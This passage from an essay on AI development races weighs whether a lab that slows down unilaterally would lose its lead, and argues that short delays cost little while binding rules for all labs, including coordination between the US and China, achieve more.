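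Her objection doesn't show that the developers are mistaken, and she herself calls it an open question what the horses contain. For people outside the industry, racing by mistake is no safer than racing for good reasons, but the remedy differs. Developers who have misjudged their own interests can be persuaded to slow down, while those who have judged them correctly will need a rule that binds their rivals too.

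### Would a slower developer simply lose?

Opponents of unilateral restraint answer that a company that slows down loses its place to a less careful one. The strongest version of this argument is that careful people should race harder. One Astral Codex Ten commenter urged people worried about AI to support as much research as possible by those who share their concerns, because a developer that is very far ahead can slow down and work on safety. The commenter cited nuclear technology, where the United States was far enough ahead to develop safety procedures and then press other countries to adopt them.

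Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the claim that a developer far ahead of its rivals has room to slow down, but getting far ahead is difficult. Rivals speed up when one developer tries to pull away, and the lead changed 17 times in 28 months without any developer keeping it. A careful developer could race for years to gain a lead large enough to slow down, and never gain one.

"Simply lose" is also too strong for short delays. If a lead lasts about seven weeks, a developer that waits six may miss one turn in the lead and take the next, as OpenAI's return to the top two in November suggests. The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back even less, because it can keep using its older models for research in the meantime. This reasoning would not apply to a delay of a year, or to a delay of any length if AI were improving itself so quickly that no one could ever catch the leader.

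The case for unilateral restraint weakens as the technology advances. While leads are short-lived, a developer that holds back gives up little, but the models in use are also less dangerous. If leads begin to last, it will give up far more, just when restraint matters most. A developer that wants its rivals to follow its example therefore has good reason to set one early.

A lab that slows down alone also does little to reduce the danger from other labs. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would. Amodei draws the same conclusion about voluntary measures in general, since a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He compares AI to aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory. He is consistent in having Anthropic slow down slightly on its own while calling for laws that would slow every company much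 more.

The argument about countries is harder to answer. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown if it keeps restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

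Whether they are right depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A six-week pause would not threaten the American lead. But Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers slowed by two years while China's continued at full speed, the United States would keep its lead only if it had been more than two years ahead or if the chip restrictions delayed China enough to make up the difference.

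The claim that the United States would lose is therefore a good argument against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but a poor one against short delays. It also assumes that China would keep racing regardless, which Grace warns against assuming without evidence. If Chinese leaders fear a loss of control as much as American leaders do, they too may prefer to slow down together. Amodei's third step is meant to find out whether they would. The two governments have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each learn what has gone wrong in the other country but doesn't limit how fast either may develop AI.
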